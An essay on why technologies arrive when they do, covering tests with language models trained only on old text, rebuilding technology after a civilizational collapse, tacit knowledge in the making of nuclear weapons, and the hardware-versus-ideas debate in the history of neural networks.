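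Societies with little or no contact give a stronger test, because they share less knowledge. Mokyr points out that Chinese navigators could find their latitude at sea without the Greek geometry and astronomy that Europeans used. When separate societies learn to do the same thing in different ways, the ability probably didn't depend on one lucky line of thought.

Differences between societies are harder to interpret. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas argues that historians of technology should give weight to unusual cases from all premodern societies, including those that did not lead to modern industry. Pacific islanders recorded navigational knowledge in stick charts, and the North American city of Cahokia became the centre of a complex society without writing. These cases show that people can solve the same problem in different ways, so a technique we consider essential may not have been.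 But the people of Cahokia may have known of something like writing and had no use for it, so its absence doesn't show that they failed to think of it.

If an isolated society lacked a technique, that suggests a missing idea only if people there had the materials and a reason to want it. We also have to be sure they lacked it. In the second century, the Kushans built wooden towers at what is now Peshawar that were perhaps 400 to 700 feet tall. Lightning repeatedly burned them down, and a historian with only the ruins would not know how tall wooden buildings could be then.

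### Language models that have read only old text

A new way to test this is to train a language model only on text from before a cutoff date and see whether it can reach an idea that people had later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to pretend it is living before the cutoff does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

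*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) likewise found that modern models instructed to write as people of the past were unconvincing. It contrasts them with GPT-1914, a model of GPT-2's class trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. GPT-1914 is free of later ideas but writes less fluently.

The largest model of this type, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter, patented in 1935, and xerography, the process used in photocopiers, which Chester Carlson patented in 1942. It also repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model with a 1911 cutoff discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915? The paper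 reports no results for any of these tests.

They did run a simpler test, in which they showed the models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some, but every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did slightly better. This shows that a model can extend an idea from outside its period after seeing examples, which is much easier than coming up with the idea.

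A failure would tell us little at present, because these models are weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested their model, TypewriterLM, on a standard set of easy science questions. It answered 43 percent correctly, while talkie scored 56 percent and GPT-2 51 percent. A modern model with about half as many parameters as TypewriterLM scored 77 percent. Some of the questions involve things nobody knew in 1913, but that explains only part of the gap. Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions only halved talkie's disadvantage against a modern model of the same design. They partly blame errors in the computer transcription of old pages.

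A success could also be misleading, because later text can leak into the training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has a new preface. Library records may also give the wrong date. Despite a filter for such material, talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

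Leakage can also happen after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie answered in modern-style lists after this process. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such leakage by limiting TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a pre-1913 source passage and a few common function words. They still consider it difficult to remove all leakage from old scanned text.

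Even one sentence of later text in a model's training data could spoil a test of invention. A sentence saying that offices copy documents with static electricity would give the model the main idea of xerography, and it might then work out the rest from pre-1931 physics. The idea would then look within reach in 1930 when it may not have been. A surprise test, which measures how low a probability a model assigns to descriptions of dated events, is a partial check for such leaks. For both talkie and TypewriterLM, surprise rises for events after the cutoff, but an average over thousands of events could hide a few leaked sentences about one invention.

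The person running the test can also leak the answer. Asking a model how to copy a page with light and static electricity gives away most of Carlson's idea. If the model instead proposes 10,000 inventions and a modern reader picks out the one that resembles xerography, the reader is using hindsight. A fair test would fix the question in advance, using only what people wanted at the time, and count the wrong answers as well as the right one.

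Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models could not have reached general relativity. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that a model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but not that it could come up with them. Models learn by reducing errors, and Newton's physics had very few. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing a hidden planet. Zahavy offers an argument, not an experiment, and every physicist of the time had just as few errors to work from. If he is right, general relativity is a poor first test, because most physicists of 1911 would have failed it too.

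If a model like talkie invented xerography, even a clean success would show only that the published knowledge of 1930 was enough to invent it. The model has read far more than any person of 1930 could have, including patents, court cases and journals from unrelated fields, so we would still not know how likely it was that one person would have read the right parts and wanted a copying machine.

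## Rebuilding technology after a collapse

A single sentence of later text can spoil a test of whether a language model can invent something from old books. Dynomight's essay on GPT-2 describes a thought experiment that deliberately gives people such a hint. A catastrophe destroys civilization a few years from now, and the survivors' descendants take a thousand years to get back to the technology of 2005. All they remember about large language models is that 10^21 FLOPs are enough to train a statistical model on a huge amount of text, and that the result is useful for generating text. Would they build one with 2005-level machines, or wait for machines like those of 2018?

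Dynomight thinks people rebuilding after a collapse would develop technology earlier than we did, but calls the question debatable. The main support for this judgement is an analogy, a story about Romans who find a chest of gold and learn to build ships.

The thought experiment tests how much of a technology's delay comes from not knowing that it is possible. The descendants have the machines of 2005 and presumably similar budgets, but they know that GPT-2 is possible, which nobody knew in our 2005. If they would build it early, our own delay came largely from that ignorance. If they would take as long as we did, the obstacle was something they couldn't learn from the sentence, such as the methods.

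An existence proof, such as "machines once wrote readable text", shows that something is possible but not how to do it. From Dynomight's sentence, the descendants would also learn roughly how much computation to pay for, what to train on and what the result is good for. With only the existence proof, a funder could not tell whether the job needed one desktop computer or a thousand BlueGene/Ls.

The number could also mislead them, because 10^21 FLOPs is the right amount only for GPT-2's methods. Dynomight lists several that nobody had in 2005, including the transformer and Adam, a rule for adjusting the weights. Descendants who used 10^21 FLOPs on a less efficient design, such as the older LSTM, would probably get a disappointing model, and they would have to decide whether their method or the legend was wrong.

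"Earlier than we did" is also a modest claim. GPT-2 came 14 years after BlueGene/L, so Dynomight would be right even if our descendants took 12 years, although hardware and methods would then explain most of the wait.

### What the descendants inherit

The result depends on what survives the collapse. The table shows four cases.

| What survives | What it would be for GPT-2 | Causes of lateness it removes | What can still hold people back |
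|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no memory that machines ever wrote text | none | hardware, ideas, money and data, as in our own history |
| An existence proof | the remembered sentence | much of the doubt that keeps money away, and the lack of a goal | finding the methods, hardware, data |
| A recipe | research papers and program code | most of the missing ideas as well | hardware, data, skill that nobody wrote down |
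| A working copy | the trained network, with a program that runs it | the need to train at all, and so the hardware, data and money for training | keeping the copy running, and understanding it well enough to make a better one |

Having a working copy helps most with a language model, because running one takes far less computation than training it. GPT-2's weights would have fitted on an ordinary hard disk in 2005. People can also copy a file exactly, so one surviving GPT-2 could supply everybody. Most technology is harder to keep going. A speaker quoted in the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* observes that later generations lived among the ruins of Rome, but that an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it.

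People with a working copy of a technology might still be unable to improve it much. Mokyr calls a technique a "singleton" if people know only that it works. He writes that people usually find singletons by accident, and that refining them soon brings diminishing returns. Descendants who could run GPT-2 but had no idea why it worked would be in that position. They could at least read the program, which specifies every operation, whereas a doctor with a jar of unexplained pills cannot tell from them how to make more.

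### What an existence proof changes

Knowing that something is possible matters most after people have tried and failed. Suppose researchers believe there is a 30 percent chance that their computers can learn to write well, and that if so, each project has a 10 percent chance of finding out how. The first project then has a 3 percent chance of success. If q is the initial belief, d is each project's chance of success when the goal is reachable, and n projects have failed, the remaining belief is

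q × (1 − d)^n / (q × (1 − d)^n + 1 − q)

After ten failures, q, the estimated probability that the goal is reachable, has fallen from 30 to 13 percent, and the eleventh project has only a 1.3 percent chance of success. A sensible funder would probably stop. The descendants know that the goal is reachable, so their q stays at 1 however many projects fail, and their eleventh project still has a 10 percent chance. These figures are invented, but they show that an existence proof helps by keeping people at work on the problem. It doesn't raise d, the chance that a project succeeds if the goal is reachable, because that takes at least part of a recipe.

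Dynomight thinks that knowing something works is worth more to a rival than knowing the details, and so doubts that AI companies make anyone much safer by keeping their methods secret. Dynomight writes that "the most dangerous thing is the demo", because everyone who sees it invests at once. Dynomight can imagine a company with a long lead preventing this by charging so little that nobody else would bother to compete, but reports that each new demonstration has instead made others invest more, and that secret details soon turn up in free programs.

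That record fits the claim but does not prove it, because computing also became cheaper over the same years, so companies would have invested more even without a demonstration. Older cases give mixed results. A demonstration can remove doubts about whether a machine works, but it cannot create a market for one. The Scheutzes completed a difference engine after only reading about Babbage's, which he never finished. The makers of the second malaria vaccine knew from the first vaccine that its protein could work. But French spinners saw a working jenny and did not adopt it, because it would not have been profitable for them.

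### Skill that nobody wrote down

The atomic bomb is a hard test for the idea that imitators are quick, since the Soviet Union knew a bomb could be built and had much of the recipe. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of these weapons to argue that part of the knowledge behind them exists only in people. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions of explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Their example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions.

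*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the two sociologists, summarises the history. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also tried at first to copy the American bomb, and also took longer than the Americans had.

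Neither the Soviet nor the British bomb project shows the effect of tacit knowledge alone. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say that producing the plutonium alone took a massive effort there. Several British scientists had worked on the American project, so Britain had some of the unwritten skill, but it was still slow. Perhaps the skill was spread among too many people for a few to carry home, or perhaps Britain was short of money. The American experience supports the first explanation. Before the work began, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

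If tacit knowledge matters this much, people can lose a technology without losing its textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stop work and train no successors, nuclear weapons will in an important sense have been uninvented, and making them again would partly require reinventing them. In the mid-1990s they counted no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in the United States. The designers they interviewed insisted that human judgement was still necessary, even though their computer programs had up to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nothing they found rules out building a cruder device within a reasonably short time. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) still lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

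Dynomight, MacKenzie and Spinardi all think written details matter less than people assume. Dynomight thinks a rival can do without them, while MacKenzie and Spinardi think a rival who has them will still be missing something. The bomb shows that imitators may build no faster than the pioneers, but it is weak evidence of how much sooner they start. If few people in the years after 2005 were trying to build something like GPT-2, most of the delay came before work began, and knowing that such a model is possible could shorten that part.

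Written instructions for building a language model probably also lose less of their usefulness over time than instructions for building a machine. The Science Museum had Babbage's drawings but nobody from his workshop to ask, and even a small test section ran years late. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits from a published description without much trouble, but he had spent years training neural networks. Descendants who had the papers but had never trained a network would have to learn by trial and error how to tell a bad idea from a programming mistake.

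### Restarting without easy coal

In Dynomight's story, the descendants have 2005 technology after a thousand years, but the story doesn't address whether they would ever get that far. The science writer Lewis Dartnell describes how people might rebuild in *The Knowledge* (2014). Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's first priorities as finding food and clean water and avoiding injury and infection. According to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), the book then sets out the minimum people would need to know to rebuild industry, covering farming, materials, medicine, power and communication.

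*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* treats collections of such knowledge as "recovery kits". It models a civilization that repeatedly collapses and recovers, and calculates the share of time it functions. If a civilization ran for 1,000 years before each collapse and needed 500 to recover, it would function two thirds of the time. A kit that cut the recovery to 250 years would raise that to 80 percent. The Svalbard seed vault in the Arctic, with over a million samples, does something similar for crops. But nobody has restarted an industry from a kit, so the benefit of kits is an assumption of the model.

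Even a complete record of technical knowledge cannot replace the fuel that people have already burned. Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, asks whether a society starting again without easily reached coal and oil could have its own industrial revolution. In a passage quoted in No Tech Magazine's *Can We Reboot Civilisation Without Fossil Fuels?* (2015), he also asks whether our progress would have stopped in the eighteenth century if the Earth had never had these deposits.

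Dartnell doubts that anyone without cheap coal would get the chance to try out wasteful prototype steam engines, in a passage of his essay reprinted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016). This resembles Devereaux's point that Newcomen's engine burned too much fuel to pay anywhere but at a coal mine. Dartnell also asks whether people could learn enough about metals, heat and mechanics to make an internal combustion engine without first practising on steam engines.

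Survivors with a good description of an efficient engine could skip some of this, including, at least in theory, Newcomen's engine. The description would help less with Dartnell's second question, because the skill of making cylinders and pistons that fit is largely unwritten. Eighteenth-century engine builders learned it from gunfounders. Survivors might have to learn it another way, perhaps by practising on scrap, which a ruined industrial world would have far more of than the eighteenth century did.

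According to Afflictor, Dartnell considers two substitutes for fossil fuel: charcoal and wood gas, which wood gives off when heated with too little air to burn completely. Both depend on how much forest a society can spare. The philosopher William MacAskill reads Dartnell's essay as concluding that it would be difficult to industrialise again with these fuels. Dartnell told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a reboot would have to follow a different path from ours because people have already dug up the easily accessible oil.

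The evidence for Dartnell's view is that easily reached deposits of fossil fuel have shrunk and that early engines burned a lot of fuel. Whether charcoal, wood gas, rivers or scrap could fill the gap is a matter of judgement, because no society has industrialised on them alone. A collapse after people had built many dams and solar panels would also leave more behind than one in 1900.

### Whether industry would come back

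The philosopher Karim Jebari's talk *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse* (2019) gives a more general reason for doubt. According to a summary by MichaelA (2020), in a forum post of the same title, many societies took up farming independently, but only one industrialised independently. We should therefore expect farming to return after a collapse, but have much less reason to expect factories. China and Bengal strengthen the case, because they seem to have had most of the ingredients historians consider necessary for industrialisation, including manufacturing that used a lot of capital, yet neither industrialised first.

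MichaelA replies that industry may have spread too quickly for anyone else to invent it separately. Suppose, again with invented figures, that four regions each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of industrialising, and that industry reached the other three within a century of the first success. The chance that none of those three industrialised independently in that time is 0.999^300, or 74 percent. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, it would be 99.7 percent. We would expect a single industrial revolution in either case, so seeing only one is weak evidence of how likely another would be. Farming spread much more slowly. If it had taken 3,000 years to reach the other three regions, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly have led at least one of them to invent it independently.

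This reply weakens Jebari's inference from the count but not the point about China and Bengal, which doesn't depend on the count. However, that point relies on a list of ingredients that may be incomplete. One reader of the post suggested that Europe's list should include the wealth of its colonies, noting that American colonies produced over 80 percent of the world's silver in the three centuries before the industrial revolution.

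Another reader, David Manheim, objected that a society recovering from a collapse would differ from eighteenth-century Bengal. He argued that earlier societies mainly lacked any awareness that progress in a given area was possible, whereas survivors would know that billions of people had once had flying machines and instant communication. He said this was the consensus among people who think about collapse, but that he was claiming so only loosely, based on a few conversations.

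Manheim's objection applies the existence-proof argument to industry as a whole, and its strength depends on why industry came late the first time. If Mokyr is right that people lacked the knowledge, remembering the aeroplane and the telephone would help a lot. If Allen and Devereaux are right that people adopted machines when they became profitable, survivors with few customers, cheap labour and no coal could remember all of it and still find a hand loom more economical.

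Population size matters too. One reader, drawing on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, suggested that maintaining even basic farming technology may take a much larger population than avoiding extinction does. If so, scattered groups of survivors would lose techniques their grandparents knew. Books and disks may also decay before anyone can use them again, so a sentence about FLOPs might not last a thousand years in a world without computers.

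Mokyr is more pessimistic than Jebari, for different reasons. He writes that if the West had never existed, humanity would probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. He argues that Western beliefs about nature differed from those of the Chinese or the Aztecs in ways that mattered for technology, without claiming they were better or deeper. Other societies had markets and good institutions, but in his view these would have produced only weak growth that wars or a rising population would have undone.

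As evidence, Mokyr points to places that rejected Western influence or could not absorb much of it, such as North Korea, Burma and parts of Papua New Guinea. He calls them a fair approximation of the whole world without the West. The evidence is weak because, as he acknowledges, these places are not a representative sample and their own reactions to the West have shaped them. He also describes the argument as a tool for understanding why the world is as it is, not for predicting what would have happened instead. The claim is therefore mostly a judgement about how knowledge grows, from a historian who has studied it closely.

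Mokyr's thought experiment doesn't transfer easily to a collapse. He imagines a world that never discovered electricity, while most survivors would inherit at least some textbooks. But his point that people struggle to adapt a technique they don't understand still applies to survivors, who would have to adapt almost everything if they had no coal.

Others think industry was much less of an accident. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, argues from multiple discovery that if we could replay history, much the same inventions would arrive in much the same order. But most of the inventors he lists shared one body of knowledge, so his examples don't show that another civilization would have acquired it. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) accounts for the industrial revolution without a special cause. It starts from the fact that world income per person stayed between about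 $450 and $700 a year, in 1990 prices, until industry arrived, and had passed $7,600 by 2008.

In a combinatorial model, people make new things by combining old ones. Ten parts make 45 possible pairs, while a hundred make 4,950, so invention can look stagnant for a very long time and then take off with no outside push. If history works that way, a recovery depends mostly on how many parts survive, and a society with scrap metal, seeds and books would start far ahead of the Middle Ages. But the historical takeoff may still have had a special cause, even though the model can produce a takeoff without one.

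Estimates of how long a recovery would take are rougher still. The literature review *How long until recovery after collapse* divides recovery into three stages, from hunting and gathering to early farming, then to a pre-industrial society, then to industry, and warns that its timings are very rough. Past recoveries, such as those after the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome, took up to a couple of thousand years. MichaelA doubts that they are good guides, since Rome fell gradually and many parts of the world were unaffected. Dynomight's thousand years is therefore an assumption made for the puzzle, and nobody has good grounds for calling it short or long.

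Survivors might also know how to do something and decide against it. Mokyr's examples are the Islamic world, where religious strictures kept out the printing press for centuries, and Tokugawa Japan, which banned firearms. Dynomight rules out one such case by assuming that AI did not cause the collapse. If it had, the survivors' descendants might pass down the sentence about 10^21 FLOPs as a warning.

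## Neural networks and language models, 1957 to 2020

Unlike the survivors in Dynomight's story, researchers in the 1950s did not know that a machine could learn to write, although some of the ideas behind GPT-2 were already in print. The table dates the main ideas, machines, data and money, with machine speeds in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

| Date | Event | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
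| 1948 | Claude Shannon describes how to predict English text from the words before it | idea |
| 1957 | Frank Rosenblatt invents the perceptron | idea |
| 1960 | The few AI research centres share computers of almost 1 MIPS that cost millions of dollars | machine |
| about 1970 | American military support for AI research falls sharply | less money |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos publishes backpropagation in his doctoral thesis | idea |
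| 1985–1986 | David Parker, then David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, publish it again | idea |
| 1988 | IBM's translation program Candide learns from the records of the Canadian parliament | data |
| 1989 | Yann LeCun and colleagues train the digit reader | idea and data |
| 1990 | Jeffrey Elman trains a recurrent network to predict text, and the power available to AI programs begins to double every year | idea and machine |
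| 2005–2007 | Researchers train neural networks on graphics chips, and NVIDIA makes the chips easier to program | machine |
| 2009 | Fei-Fei Li's group releases ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs | data |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition | all four |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | idea |
| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | all four |
| 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3, which cost perhaps $5 million to train | money |

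### Why one layer was not enough

A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Its date depends on which event one counts. MIT FutureTech gives 1957, and *Programming Paradigms*, a 1989 column in a computing magazine, gives 1958. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) dates the publication of its learning rule to 1960. Bernard Widrow developed a similar unit, the Adaline, at Stanford in the same years.

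A single unit with two inputs can learn a rule only if a straight line on a graph can separate the yes cases from the no cases. Suppose each input is either +1 or −1, and the unit should answer yes when they match. The two yes cases lie at opposite corners of a square and the two no cases at the other corners, so no straight line separates them. The unit can still learn 14 of the 16 possible rules for two inputs, but a unit with many inputs can learn only a small fraction of the possible rules.

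Units arranged in several layers can represent the other rules, but they are harder to train. The examples give the correct output for the last layer, so a program can correct its weights, but they don't give the correct output for units in earlier layers.

Backpropagation solves this with calculus. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. This works only if the output of each unit changes smoothly. Early units jumped from no to yes at the threshold, so a slight change in a weight usually changed nothing. Widrow and Lehr point out that a digital computer can calculate a jump more easily than a smooth curve, so scarce computing power may have encouraged a design that backpropagation could not train.

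In the 1960s, Widrow's group, which had found a learning rule for single-layer networks, tried and failed to find one for networks with several layers. It then turned to adaptive filters, single-layer devices that adjust themselves to remove noise or echoes from a signal, and worked on them for 20 years. Telephone companies used the filters for long-distance calls. The missing rule seems to have held the group back more than the lack of a faster machine.

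Widrow and Lehr write that the idea of passing errors backwards through a system existed in the calculus of variations centuries before anyone applied it to neural networks, and that engineers had used it widely in control problems since the 1960s. Werbos worked out his version in 1971, but it remained almost unknown. Parker found it again in 1982, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did so soon after he published. According to *Programming Paradigms*, people had to discover it three times "before the discovery stuck".

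The first two discoveries came eleven years apart, which suggests that no newly available part or tool prompted them. The mathematics was old enough that researchers in 1960 could probably have found the method. If so, the delay from 1960 was about eleven years for the discovery and twenty-five for general use.

Widrow and Lehr think backpropagation finally caught on largely because Rumelhart and his colleagues presented it so clearly. Cheaper machines probably helped too. A typical AI researcher's computer was no faster in 1985 than in 1974, but it cost about a hundredth as much (see the prices below), so far more people could try the method themselves.

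### McCarthy against Moravec

AI researchers argued about hardware from the start. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon asked for money for ten people to study artificial intelligence for two months. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they allowed that computers might be too slow and small to imitate many higher functions of the brain, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the main problem was that nobody could write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

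Hans Moravec, a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford, came to the opposite view while trying to make a computer see. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), he compared human vision with the laboratory's PDP-10. The optic nerve has a million fibres and carries about ten images a second. He estimated that the visual part of the brain is deep enough to apply a thousand simple operations to each point of each image, which makes 10 billion operations a second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to every point of a million-point image, which is about 6,000 operations a second. The brain was therefore about 1.6 million times faster. He reduced this to 100,000 because a clever program need not apply every operation everywhere.

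Moravec compared AI to flight. Inventors struggled to fly with weak engines, but "with enough power anything will fly", and once crude aeroplanes flew, engineers could improve them by experiment. He thought researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only machines powerful enough to run them.

McCarthy called that claim "simply false" in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), and he had a good argument. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 could do all the visual system's processing of one image in 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If a brute-force method existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it slowly on a single picture, but he had not.

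Slow computers would still have made the method hard to find, because at 44 hours a picture, testing a hundred variants of a program on one picture would have taken half a year. McCarthy partly conceded this. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power, but he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted.

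McCarthy did not change his mind about the machines. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He also thought, in effect, that AI could have been conceived much earlier. In a recorded talk, *AI will be simple*, he predicted that the hardest part of a future AI textbook would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years before. He said that Gottfried Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole developed 150 years later.

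### Thirty years at one MIPS

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argues that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program "barely budged from 1 MIPS".

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate cost | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | as much as a supercomputer of 1998 | a good fraction of 1 |
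| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | a million dollars or more | just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

Computing became cheaper, but budgets shrank and more groups shared them, so each researcher bought a cheaper machine that was only as fast as the old one. If a researcher in 1990 could have spent a million dollars, as laboratories did in the 1970s, the money would have bought about 1,000 MIPS, though spread across a thousand separate computers.

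Moravec's figures do not fit easily with the trend Sevilla and colleagues found in training computation, which doubled every 21 months. That rate implies growth of about 145,000-fold from 1960 to 1990. Both could be true if training runs became much longer, since a researcher could leave a workstation running for days more easily than a shared machine. But the trend up to 2010 is based on only 19 systems, and Moravec's table describes typical machines. Moravec also writes in his essay that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s.

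The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's machine or the best one. If it was the typical machine, funders should have given supercomputers to a few researchers and fired the rest. He also noted that Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and reading handwriting, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields depended on computing power. They had instead chosen problems they believed depended on how much knowledge a program contained. Progress that followed computer speed in the fields they avoided is weak evidence about the problems they chose.

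Moravec answered that even all the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought a supercomputer. He also blamed McCarthy's attitude, but considered it a minor reason. Some laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors. Moravec spent a sabbatical trying to run his robot program on one, but never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

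To explore Hanson's suggestion, Moravec worked out how long AI would take if the price of computing halved every year:

years to wait = log₂(power needed / power each researcher has now)

In Moravec's model, if human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and each researcher has 100 MIPS, the wait is 20 years. Firing seven eighths of the researchers and giving their money to the rest would multiply each remaining researcher's computing power by eight and save three years. Concentrating all the money on ten people would save six or seven years, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model still needed an estimate of how many experiments the job would take and how that number depends on people and machines. Nobody had that estimate, so neither could settle the argument.

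Moravec also had a larger plan. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls calculating in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the moon landing could link a million microprocessors within ten years for a few billion dollars, giving a trillion operations a second. By the end of the decade it was clear to him that nobody would pay for it. This is some evidence that money was missing, because Moravec had both the idea and a cost estimate. But the machine would also have needed a program to run, and in 1974 the best candidate was in a thesis that almost nobody had read. When people asked McCarthy (1987) how long human-level AI would take, he could only say between 5 and 500 years.

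Later events support McCarthy on chess and Moravec on images and text. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes. Stockfish 8 needs only about 80,000 to reach Kasparov's level. In chess, better programs could replace nearly all the computing power, as McCarthy expected, though programmers used fast computers to find the improvements. No comparable saving is known for images or text, where Moravec's argument was always stronger. *Ripples and Puddles* describes the belief that existing hardware was sufficient as plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

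### Did ideas follow the machines?

Brown and Fogelson of MIT FutureTech argue a modern version of Moravec's view, that hardware efficiency held AI back. They add that ideas and data depended on cheaper computation. Shannon and Rosenblatt had the basic ideas by 1957. Rosenblatt discussed networks with many layers in 1962, and several people found early versions of backpropagation before it became popular. Brown and Fogelson think that with faster machines, good results would have come sooner and shown researchers which ideas to pursue.

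The argument also applies to data. Most of the text on the web could not exist until millions of people owned cheap computers, because those people wrote it. Turning scanned old books into text requires software that recognises letters, which improves with computing power. This dependence on computers explains why GPT-2's training text did not exist in 1990, but it explains image data less fully, because people also had to label the photographs.

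Dynomight's loop also begins with cheaper computing, but in it money and ideas are causes as well as effects. The two accounts disagree about how much earlier AI would have come if someone had improved only the ideas. It should have come hardly any earlier on MIT FutureTech's account, whereas on Dynomight's a good idea could also start the loop.

MIT FutureTech quotes Widrow and Lehr as contemporary evidence that slow computers kept networks small. But in the same sentence, they say that small networks had solved "some surprisingly difficult problems". Networks of fewer than 150 units had produced speech, steered simulated vehicles and detected undersea mines. Widrow and Lehr blamed the ordinary computers of the time for slow progress in machine vision, but they also warned that a machine as powerful as the brain would do little good unless people learned to coordinate its thousands of processors.

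Their own history fits Dynomight's loop better. Widrow's group left neural networks because it could not train several layers, and the wider field shrank too. *Programming Paradigms* describes the perceptron as a popular subject with hundreds of papers until "the bottom dropped out, and so did the funding". People came back after backpropagation became popular. DARPA, the American military's research agency, reported that almost 2,000 people attended a 1987 neural network meeting in San Diego. The typical machine stayed at 1 MIPS throughout, so faster hardware did not cause the revival, although cheaper hardware let more people take part.

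Hardware efficiency also explains less about the years from 1960 to 1990 than MIT FutureTech's argument requires, because money and researchers' opinions limited the size of experiments at least as much as the price of a MIPS did. A MIPS became at least a thousand times cheaper in that time, but AI researchers used the gain to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones, partly because they had less money and partly because many agreed with McCarthy that they did not need more power.

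### An old method on a graphics card

The best evidence that slow computers made good ideas look bad comes from programs that read handwritten digits. Researchers trained these programs on a standard set of 60,000 digits and tested them on another 10,000. In 2003 the best program misread 0.40 percent of the test digits. By 2010 the record had fallen only to 0.39 percent, even though researchers kept inventing more complicated methods.

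Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used ordinary backpropagation to train plain networks with up to nine hidden layers and 12 million weights. Most researchers believed this did not work for networks with many layers, because the correction signal weakens as it passes back through them. Cireşan and colleagues wondered whether the networks simply needed more training.

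An ordinary processor would have taken weeks or months to test this, so they used a graphics card, which ran the calculation 40 times faster. Their best network trained for 114.5 hours and misread 35 of the 10,000 digits, or 0.35 percent. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* that combining several networks reduced the error rate to 0.31 percent.

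At one fortieth of the speed, the five days would have become about six months. The processors of the late 1990s were at least another 20 times slower, so the same experiment would have taken more than ten years on one of them. Nobody would have run an experiment that long to test a method that most researchers considered hopeless.

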